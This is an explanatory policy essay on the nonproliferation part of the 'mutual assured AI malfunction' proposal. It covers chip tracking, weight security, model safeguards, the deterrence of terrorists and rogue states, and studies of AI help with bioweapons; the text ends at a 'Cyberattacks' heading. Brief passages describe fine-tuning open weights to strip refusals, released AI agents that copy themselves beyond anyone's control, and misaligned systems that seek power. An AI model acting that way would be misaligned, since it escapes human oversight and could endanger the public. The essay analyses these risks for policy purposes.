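# Keeping Advanced AI from Terrorists and Rogue States: The Nonproliferation Half of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

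## What does the proposal ask for, and against whom?

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous technology, its inputs or the know-how behind it from spreading to more actors. Governments have practised it for decades with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed doing the same with advanced artificial intelligence. They worry that AI systems with the skills of an expert virologist or a capable hacker would enable people to cause mass harm that they could not cause on their own.

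Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang posted the paper on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI at the time, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The paper is advice from private authors and binds no government. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, used the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* to urge policymakers to act on the paper, and called it the most implementable approach so far.

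The plan combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is aimed at the great powers. It rests on the argument that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage the attempt. The plan calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and pariah states, which may not respond to such threats. Competitiveness means strengthening the state itself by making AI chips at home so that a war over Taiwan does not cut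 off the supply, bringing AI into the armed forces, writing legal rules for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), and softening the upheaval that automation may bring.

Six months after the paper proposing MAIM appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Every objection they addressed concerned the threat of sabotage between states, and they did not discuss terrorists obtaining chips. They also corrected a common reading of the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, in which rivals disable an AI project before it can threaten them.

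### Chips, weights and access

The nonproliferation half is hard to understand without knowing what an AI model physically is. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. To train one, developers start with roughly random weights, feed in huge quantities of text and other data, measure the error in the model's output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and for behaving as the developer wants, which includes refusing certain requests.

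All this arithmetic runs on specialised chips, and the largest models need tens of thousands of them working together for weeks or months. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast interview, Hendrycks roughly estimated the price of a single chip at $30,000 or more. At that price, ten thousand chips cost at least $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

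Running a finished model is much cheaper than training it. The chips pass the user's input through the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. A company with millions of customers still needs data centres full of chips for this, but one copy of a large model can run on a few servers, and a small model can run on a laptop. The main expense is therefore training, which happens once and produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model. They can also train it a little further, which is often enough to remove its refusals.

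The developer of a closed model keeps that file of weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. Each request goes to the developer, who can inspect, record or refuse it, close the customer's account, and tighten the rules overnight if a weakness turns up. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download. Researchers and small firms gain a good deal from this, since they can study the model, adapt it, and use it without sending their data to another company. But the developer cannot recall the file or see what people do with it.

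A terrorist group that wants a dangerous model has three routes to one. It can train its own, which takes many chips. It can obtain the weights of a model that someone else has trained. Or it can use a closed model as an ordinary customer and try to get around its refusals. The proposal includes one control for each route.

### Who counts as a rogue actor

The authors want to keep advanced AI from "rogue actors", which they define as terrorist groups and small pariah states. The term excludes China and Russia. The authors expect deterrence to restrain both countries and hope both will help against everyone else.

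In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks used "rogue actors" more loosely, as shorthand for terrorists and for actors who are imprudent, not very rational or without an instinct for self-preservation. This definition is based on how actors behave, while the paper's is based on what they are, so the two cover slightly different groups. A small, isolated state whose rulers care above all about staying in power is a rogue actor under the paper's definition but arguably not under the interview's. North Korea, which the paper names when it discusses the tactics of rogue states, looks like such a state. The difference matters because the argument for nonproliferation relies on the claim that rogue actors do not respond to threats, which is much easier to defend for an apocalyptic sect than for a government.

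Hendrycks also sorts the problem by capability. An AI with expert knowledge of virology would be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, but he thinks it would interest a superpower less, and he would not expect one great power to sabotage another's data centre over it. He compares it to biological and chemical weapons, the "poor man's atom bombs" that large states had reason to ban because weaker actors could use them to threaten the strong. An AI that could find nuclear submarines under the ocean would be of little use to terrorists, but it could strip a nuclear state of its ability to strike back, and he expects rivals to sabotage that sort of advance. Some forms of cyberattack might fall into both categories.

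This sorting will be harder in practice. When Frazier asked whether China might quietly help a militant group in order to draw the United States into a conflict, Hendrycks answered that advanced abilities are intertwined, so a state would struggle to share some and withhold the rest. He meant this as a reason for states not to try, but it also makes it hard to separate the capabilities that belong to deterrence from those that belong to nonproliferation, since a single general-purpose model may well have both kinds.

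Whether China is a target also becomes less clear when the subject is chips. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their controls at rogue states and non-state groups that might gather large amounts of computing power, but their example of smuggling is chips going to China. The same inspectors, using the same shipping records, would catch both kinds of traffic, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask which kind the system is meant to stop.

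### The three levers

Each lever in the paper has a model in the control of weapons of mass destruction.

| Lever | What it protects | Measures proposed | Analogue in weapons control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | High-end AI chips | Records of who owns each chip; monitoring of shipments; inspections and tamper-evident cameras in data centres; stronger enforcement of export rules; verified disposal of old chips; location checks built into the chip | Restrictions on fissile material and on the precursors of chemical weapons |
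| Information security | Model weights and sensitive research | Protection against outside hackers and against insiders who steal or leak | Protection of classified information about weapons |
| AI security | The abilities of models already in use | Testing for dangerous abilities; training models to refuse; filters and monitoring; checks on who the customer is | Screening of orders by companies that synthesise DNA |

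Compute security is the most concrete of the three. The proposal calls for states to know where every high-end chip is, much as they try to track fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon). Most of the measures are ordinary bookkeeping and policing. The new ones are built into the chip, which could report roughly where it is and so reveal if it was sold to a firm in one country but switched on in another. According to the proposal, changes to firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, could provide some of these features without a costly redesign.

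Hendrycks wants information security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* compared the protection that weights need to the protection of classified intelligence, but Hendrycks does not think AI companies can keep a superpower out, and he is not sure that they should try. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he said that an unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would expose nearly everything that goes on inside the leading American developers. He thought real security against China would mean dismissing Chinese researchers, requiring security clearances for everyone else and perhaps moving the whole workforce to a remote site, which would take years and wreck the companies' competitiveness.

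A second reason for stopping short comes from the deterrence half of the plan. MAIM works only if rivals can see one another's AI projects and reach them, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening projects in ways that a rival might take for a serious escalation. Deterrence therefore needs projects to be somewhat open to foreign intelligence services, while nonproliferation needs them closed. Hendrycks and Khoja try to reconcile the two with security that is tight enough to keep out a terrorist group but loose enough for a superpower to see in. It is far from obvious that anyone can build this. A superpower that gets in to look may also copy the weights, which could then leak from its own systems as well.

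AI security concerns models that customers can already use. The comparison is with some companies that make DNA to order, which check each requested sequence against known pathogens, refuse the dangerous orders, and fill the rest as usual. An AI developer could likewise refuse the small share of requests that bear on mass harm, and give biologists whose identity it has checked access to some of the riskier material. AI security also covers the danger that, even without a malicious user, people lose control of AI systems that are carrying out AI research largely on their own.

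Hendrycks thinks the burden on developers is light. He told Frazier and colleagues that testing a chatbot for malicious uses takes about a week before release and that safeguards against help with biological weapons are "pretty easy" to add. He was speaking as an adviser to a company that has to do this work, about the chatbots of early 2025, and he acknowledged that agents might force a harder trade-off between safety and speed. He doesn't expect companies to do much more voluntarily. He thinks competition largely determines what they do, and that public pressure might at best move another one per cent of their budgets into safety. That is why he addresses most of the plan to governments. Governments would track the chips and give companies a reason to add safeguards that the market does not reward.

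### How much control is enough

The proposal relies on layers of imperfect defence rather than on any one lever holding by itself. An attacker who gets past one layer still faces the next, and the argument is that enough layers reduce the danger to a tolerable level. Aviation and computer security use the same reasoning, which is sound as long as the layers fail independently.

If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model, information security and AI security fail together, because a terrorist no longer has to steal the weights or get past the developer's safeguards. The only remaining barrier is access to chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Much of the scheme therefore depends on decisions about what to publish, which developers mostly make for themselves.

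The proposal calls for "medium control", a position between free release and a state monopoly. Under free release, anyone may have the weights of any model, whatever it can do. A state monopoly would be something like the "Manhattan Project" for AI that some Americans had called for in 2024. Hendrycks rejects the monopoly on practical grounds. He told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would spot the data centre and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. Rivals would read the project as a bid for dominance and move to stop it. Under medium control, private companies still build and sell AI, and most of what they make circulates freely, but states keep track of the chips and access to the most dangerous abilities is restricted.

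Hendrycks would rather name dangerous abilities one at a time than wait for a general threshold such as "artificial general intelligence", because models improve unevenly and may reach expert level in virology well before they can do many things that people find easy. He most often cites expert-level virology and the ability to attack critical infrastructure.

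## Why is deterrence not enough for terrorists and rogue states?

Deterrence gives an enemy reasons not to attack but leaves it able to. A threat works only if the state making it knows whom it is threatening and can reach something they value, and if they believe the threat. Great powers fit this description well because they have capitals, armies, expensive data centres and governments that want to survive, but twenty people in a rented flat may not fit it at all. If nobody can influence such a group's intent, the remaining option is to limit its capability.

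The case for adding nonproliferation to deterrence runs as follows:

1. Capable AI could let a small group do harm that once took the resources of a state.
2. A threat stops an actor only if others can find that actor, if it has something to lose, and if it weighs the loss before acting.
3. Some terrorist groups, and perhaps some governments, do not meet these conditions.
4. Threats will therefore not stop everyone, and a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.
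5. So states also have to keep chips, weights and dangerous abilities away from these actors.

### The arithmetic of many groups

The more groups are capable of an attack, the more likely an attack becomes, even if each group's chance of attacking stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups could each carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that all of them hold back that year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack. With only 50 such groups, the chance of at least one attack is about 5 per cent.

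Deterrence could in theory reduce the risk just as much by making every group less willing to attack, but it would have to cut each of the 1,000 groups' yearly chance of attacking to a twentieth of its original level. Halving each group's chance would still leave a 39 per cent chance of at least one attack each year. Even 50 groups, each with the original yearly chance, would have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one attack over ten years.

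The independence assumption is unrealistic because groups imitate one another, react to the same wars and might all use the same leaked model. If attacks cluster and their average number stays the same, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than 63 per cent, but a bad year could bring several.

The example also treats all groups as equally dangerous. If nearly all the risk came from 50 fanatical groups, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack in a year would still be about 64 per cent, and keeping AI from the other 950 groups would achieve almost nothing. The controls have to stop the groups most determined to attack, which are also likely to try hardest to evade them.

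### Can states deter terrorists?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration's national security strategy declared that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, and many scholars agreed. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argued otherwise in *Deterring Terrorism*, written when suicide attacks were rising fast, from 41 in the 1980s to 174 between 2000 and 2003. They answered three common objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" for a state to retaliate against.

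They define deterrence as a threat or action that makes an adversary expect worse consequences for doing something, combined with an offer, often unspoken, of something better if the adversary refrains. Without the offer the threat is useless, because a group that expects the same bombing whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

Trager and Zagorcheva respond to the objection that terrorists are too irrational to deter by arguing that terrorist groups usually have ranked goals and choose violence as a means to them. Deterrence requires only that costs and benefits have enough influence on what a group decides, not that the group be perfectly rational.

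They regard commitment as the hardest problem. A suicide bomber on the way to a target is probably beyond the reach of threats, but a large attack also depends on leaders, financiers and suppliers, and some of these people have more to lose. It takes time as well. Mohamed Atta was recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996, five years before he flew an airliner into the World Trade Center. At each stage a participant should hold back if

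*q* × *C* > *p* × *B*,

where *q* is the chance of detection and punishment, *C* is the cost of the punishment, *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *B* is the value of success to the participant. Early in a plot *p* is small, so even a modest risk of punishment may be enough.

Capable AI could upset this calculation. If a model replaces a scarce expert, the plot needs fewer people, and that hired expert may well have been the easiest person for the police to deter. If the model also makes success more likely or shortens the preparation, *p* rises and the authorities have less time to intervene. The argument that terrorists can be deterred is strongest for long plots with many participants, which AI might make unnecessary.

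States can also threaten a group's cause, which may matter more to its members than their lives. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines, on the condition that it keep its distance from al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva thought such pressure might even lead the group to provide intelligence on al-Qaeda's operatives. They also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant movement, promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local ally promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared.

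States have often found terrorists when they made it a priority, and they can damage a group's cause without finding every member, so the "return address" objection is weaker than it looks. Groups scattered among a population are harder to find. Trager and Zagorcheva count Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as one of these groups. Aum Shinrikyo is a more worrying model for AI misuse than a separatist movement with territory and negotiable demands.

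The 2001 attacks do not prove that deterrence fails against terrorists, because the United States may not have seriously tried to deter Osama bin Laden. Between 1983 and 1998 the country suffered about 2,400 terrorist incidents and retaliated with military force only three times, so bin Laden had some reason to expect a mild response.

Even so, Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a highly committed group whose aims are completely opposed to those of the state it threatens. They think such groups are rare and, from the American point of view, include only parts of al-Qaeda. They also warn that a group that seems quiet may only be holding back while it prepares a larger attack. A policy that deters most groups most of the time is a success against ordinary terrorism, but it may not be against engineered pandemics, because the few groups it fails to deter could do most of the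 harm. Much of the case for nonproliferation therefore holds despite the evidence that most terrorists can be deterred.

Terrorist leaders have rejected unconventional weapons for different reasons. Ismail Abu Shanab, a Hamas leader, said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching. That objection might hold even if better weapons became available. According to former CIA director George Tenet, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack in New York because he thought it was not impressive enough. A weapon that killed far more people would remove that reason for restraint.

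### Denial as a form of deterrence

All of this concerns deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial instead convinces an attacker that the attempt will fail or achieve too little to be worth the trouble. Reinforced cockpit doors, for example, may persuade a hijacker not to try. Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work to some degree against every kind of terrorist group, including those that do not fear punishment.

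Nonproliferation would deter in this way too. A group that expects to be refused chips by suppliers and answers by AI models may give up. Denial can therefore change intentions as well as capabilities, so the contrast between deterring states and denying terrorists is too simple. But a control on capability does not need to change anyone's mind. A filter that blocks a dangerous request works just as well on someone who expected the filter to fail.

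That extra protection matters because poor odds will not discourage an attacker who values the attempt itself. Al-Qaeda plotted against airliners in 2006, 2009 and 2010, although they were among the best-protected civilian targets in the world. Even failed plots brought it publicity and burdened its enemies.

Reducing the number of capable groups also makes it easier to threaten those that remain. A state has only so many investigators, translators and soldiers, so a threat that is credible against one group may not be credible against dozens at once. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state could promise to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, which would give each group a reason to be less violent than the others. A government might manage this with 50 groups it knows about, but it could hardly do so with 1,000, many of which it had never heard of.

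### Are North Korea and Iran undeterrable, or merely weak?

Unlike a scattered sect, North Korea and Iran have capitals and armed forces that other states can threaten. Both have been on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and even people who doubt that threats work on terrorists often think they work on sponsors. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a well-armed sponsor may get away with helping in small attacks but must expect a proportionate response to a very large one, so powerful states can probably still deter it from helping with mass murder.

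Some states have changed course when threatened. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on its border with Syria and threatened to invade, and Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the Kurdish militant leader it had been sheltering. After September 2001 the United States threatened Pakistan, which broke with the Taliban, at least officially. Threats are less useful when terrorists have gained influence over their hosts, as al-Qaeda had over the Taliban government in Afghanistan.

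A sponsor that secretly provides a weapon must worry that investigators will trace it. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, President Bush warned that he would hold the country fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. Nuclear material carries physical clues to its origin, which makes such a warning more credible. But the clues are not always enough. Libya gave the United States a sample of uranium gas in 2004, and years later experts were still unsure where it had come from.

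Model weights would probably be harder to trace than a bomb. A copied file is identical to the original unless somebody has marked it, and a pathogen made with an AI model's help might contain no sign of which model was used. A government could therefore pass on a model with less fear of discovery.

Carelessness is even harder to punish. A threat to attack Russia or Pakistan if terrorists stole a nuclear weapon from a badly guarded store would not be believable, since both could strike back. It would also discourage them from cooperating to secure their stocks. The same would be true of a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state if it let a dangerous AI model leak.

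North Korea and Iran are better described as weak than as undeterrable, though their weakness still gives stronger states reasons to keep advanced AI from them. Better cyberweapons would let a poor state threaten richer ones, or steal in amounts too small to provoke a war. A government short of money might sell its AI, and one close to collapse might decide that it had nothing left to lose. But some of these are just reasons for strong states to keep their advantage. North Korea could argue that the policy is meant to deny it a means of defence, an argument that a sect trying to start a pandemic could not plausibly make. The claim that everyone benefits from nonproliferation is therefore easier to defend when it concerns terrorists than when it concerns pariah states.

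### AI agents that nobody controls

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat "unleashed AI agents" as a nonproliferation problem. These are AI programs that someone has released, through malice or carelessness, and that keep acting with no one in control. The case for prevention is that threats may be useless once an agent is loose. Investigators may not know who released it, and punishing that person would not stop it. If the agent has copied itself to other computers, destroying one copy may make little difference.

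An agent could become dangerous even if the person who released it meant no harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the risk that a system whose goals conflict with human values might seek power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Their paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of thinking. Such a system might have something to lose and might, in principle, respond to threats. But relying on this would be reckless, because a government would have to find out what the system valued and convince it both that the threat was real and that cooperation would spare it.

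Prevention can begin before an agent is released. An agent that runs on its own needs weights and enough chips to use them, so protecting the weights and tracking chips would leave fewer people able to release a dangerous one. Deterrence still has some use at this stage, because a careless developer has money, a career and a reputation to lose. The prospect of prosecution might make the developer test an agent more thoroughly before releasing it.

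### Where the two halves support each other

The deterrence half of the plan also depends on the nonproliferation half. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM would fail if reckless actors acquired large stocks of chips. The great powers would then face an actor that could build dangerous AI and was not inclined to stop when threatened. They would have to carry out the sabotage they had threatened, and perhaps repeat it whenever the project recovered. They would also have to find and watch each additional large cluster of chips.

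More competitors would also create more occasions for war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it with AGI has an incentive to attack first. They think this is especially plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI that way. Great powers would struggle to make that promise credible. A militant group whose leaders change every few months could hardly do so at all, so other states would have little alternative to force.

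Tracking chips helps with both nonproliferation and deterrence, since records that expose smuggling can also show where a rival state might be training a model. Hendrycks argues that powerful states would want one another to keep good records, just as the United States benefits when Russia knows where its own fissile material is. In practice, rivals may not cooperate so readily.

### Where they conflict

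Deterrence and nonproliferation conflict over information security, because the openness that lets rivals watch and sabotage a project also makes its model weights easier to steal. How much they conflict depends on the kind of sabotage.

The conflict between securing a project's weights and leaving the project open to sabotage is mildest for physical attacks, since cutting off a data centre's electricity does not require access to the files inside. A project could therefore keep its weights secure while remaining open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider war.

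Covert cyberattacks are the milder form of sabotage that rivals would be expected to try first, but an intruder who can tamper with a training run may also be able to copy the model. Judging a project's progress raises a similar difficulty, because rivals cannot tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are serving customers or training a much more powerful model.

The proposed compromise, security that stops terrorists but not superpowers, corresponds to the third or fourth level on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute.

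Its weak point is that a superpower might take a copy and guard it less well than the developer does. An employee could sell the copy, an intelligence service could give it to an allied militia, or another state could steal it. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its copy in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 5 per cent with one holder and about 19 per cent with four independent holders. A terrorist group that could never break into an American AI company might find an easier target among the other holders.

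A state that stole a dangerous model would have reason to keep it from terrorists, who might use it against that state too. This makes a deliberate transfer less likely, but the state could still fail to protect the files. American developers also have strong reasons to guard their weights, yet Hendrycks doubts that they can stop a superpower from stealing them.

Rivals might check on each other without access to the weights. Under the proposal, an AI system could inspect a project's code and report only whether it complied with an agreed rule, perhaps with a yes or no. This would give the rival some reassurance without revealing the developer's secrets. The technology still needs work, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system and agree on what it should check. Without something like it, the plan involves a greater risk that weights will spread, in return for a better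 chance that the great powers can deter one another.

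## How much does AI help a would-be attacker?

The case for nonproliferation assumes that AI could make small groups far more dangerous. If that is wrong, tracking chips and guarding weights would be expensive and prevent little harm. Whether it does depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. A model can pass a difficult virology exam and still give no uplift to someone who cannot act on its answers.

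### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 sarin attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They describe the sect as having limited expertise and argue that a similar group with AI could cause far more harm.

The sect had more expertise than "limited expertise" suggests. It recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, as Peter Bergen, a historian of al-Qaeda, points out in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

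The biological programme failed completely. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Between 1990 and 1993 the sect tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and sprayed large quantities of liquid around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. One member nearly drowned in a tank of what was supposed to be one of the deadliest poisons known but showed no sign of illness. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the sect never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium.

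On one reading, AI would have prevented this sort of failure. The head of the programme knew about viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria, and the sect could not hire a consultant without risking exposure. He could have consulted an AI model instead, and might have learned early on that his product was harmless.

The other reading is that attackers never mainly lacked advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a thing and often cannot explain. Some of this knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet anthrax program. The scientists who designed an anthrax weapon sent full instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but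 the factory still took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. If Soviet specialists could not produce the weapon from instructions and samples alone, a sect using a chatbot would presumably struggle too.

Chemical weapons may require less hands-on skill than biological ones. Trained chemists can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, Danzig said in remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". This fits Aum's record, since its sarin killed people and its germs did not. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier, and they cite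 a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success suggests that determined amateurs can do difficult chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biological weapons because he did not work with living organisms.

Aum is a poor test of either reading because so much went wrong at once. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined because the sect would probably have failed to grow a dangerous strain even if it had obtained one, and would probably have failed to spread it even if it had grown it. He blames much of this on bungling that a more patient group might avoid.

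The number of obstacles matters because a plot must get past all of them. If a plot has four stages, each with a 30 per cent chance of success once the group has completed the stage before, its overall chance of success is about 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴). AI that doubles the chance at one stage raises the overall chance to only 1.6 per cent, while AI that doubles it at all four raises the overall chance to about 13 per cent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments look only at the first stage, the design of the germ, and ignore production, stabilisation and delivery. She is right that this can exaggerate the danger, but it can also hide some of it, because a general-purpose model might help with logistics and planning as well as biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*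 that researchers understand this operational side less well.

### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then on sale from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each task but no protocol or teacher. The graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

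Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) made up the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without AI (6.6 per cent) completed it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share completing each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce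 the chance of success, have no effect or increase it greatly. The researchers chose this analysis after the planned one found so few successes, so it deserves less weight than a result from an analysis planned in advance.

For the three-task core sequence, the same model gave an estimated improvement of only about 1.3 times, with a similarly wide range, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for every stage of a plot.

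Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the eight weeks. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a beginner had no way to recognize.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result therefore rules out a dramatic effect from those models on those beginners, but not a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

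The trial is even weaker evidence about an attacker in late 2026. Its newest models came out in August 2025, near its end, and later ones can use other software and work through long tasks with less guidance. The participants had eight weeks, could not study at home and had four hours of training in using AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. A committed group could spend years learning to do better. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not have to make a weapon. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

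### Expert knowledge in the wrong hands

Tests of knowledge look much more alarming. In 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments, meant to measure the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the same result but calls the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested".

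The AI group in the laboratory trial also had access to o3, but it completed the core sequence no more often than the other group. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, with the relevant details already picked out. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when the answer is wrong. Most earlier biology tests also asked only one question at a time, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) observes, whereas people using a chatbot for a long project ask follow-up questions.

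How much AI helps an attacker probably depends heavily on the user's expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds mixed evidence on whether AI helps novices and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. When Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally sped up experts but misled novices, according to Transformer. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about a disgruntled virologist than about an untrained fanatic. FBI investigators concluded that an insider, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

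This complicates the argument for nonproliferation, which is mostly about people who lack skills. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and almost none of these people attack anyone. AI could enable attacks by the far larger number of angry people without training, but the laboratory trial found little sign of that with the models of 2025. It could also make the rare malicious expert more dangerous, and such an expert may pass any check on professional credentials.

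Some experts have found the models' answers frightening. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) recounts that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing a chatbot for its developer when it explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. His reaction is evidence that the answer was plausible to an expert, but not that someone without his training could have carried it out. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted in Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, said that even experienced people have trouble turning a virus into a weapon.

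Specialised biological tools are a concern as well as chatbots, because they can design proteins and even simple organisms. Bergen reports that Stanford scientists announced in August 2026 that AI had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. Using such tools still takes training and a good laboratory, though chatbots that operate the tools for a user could reduce the training needed.

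### What developers' thresholds mean

AI companies have to decide how to release a model without knowing how much it would help an attacker. They set capability thresholds in advance and add protections when a model reaches one, or when they can no longer rule out that it has.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold similarly covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, while its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The difference matters for judging the risk of terrorism, because a model well short of CB-2 could still help someone reproduce a weapon that states built decades ago.

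In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger protections, but said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". In the June 2026 system card (the developer's test report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

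Companies judge under uncertainty whether their own models have crossed a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than having observed such help. Treating each crossed threshold as a measurement of uplift would therefore overstate what is known.

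### Cyberattacks

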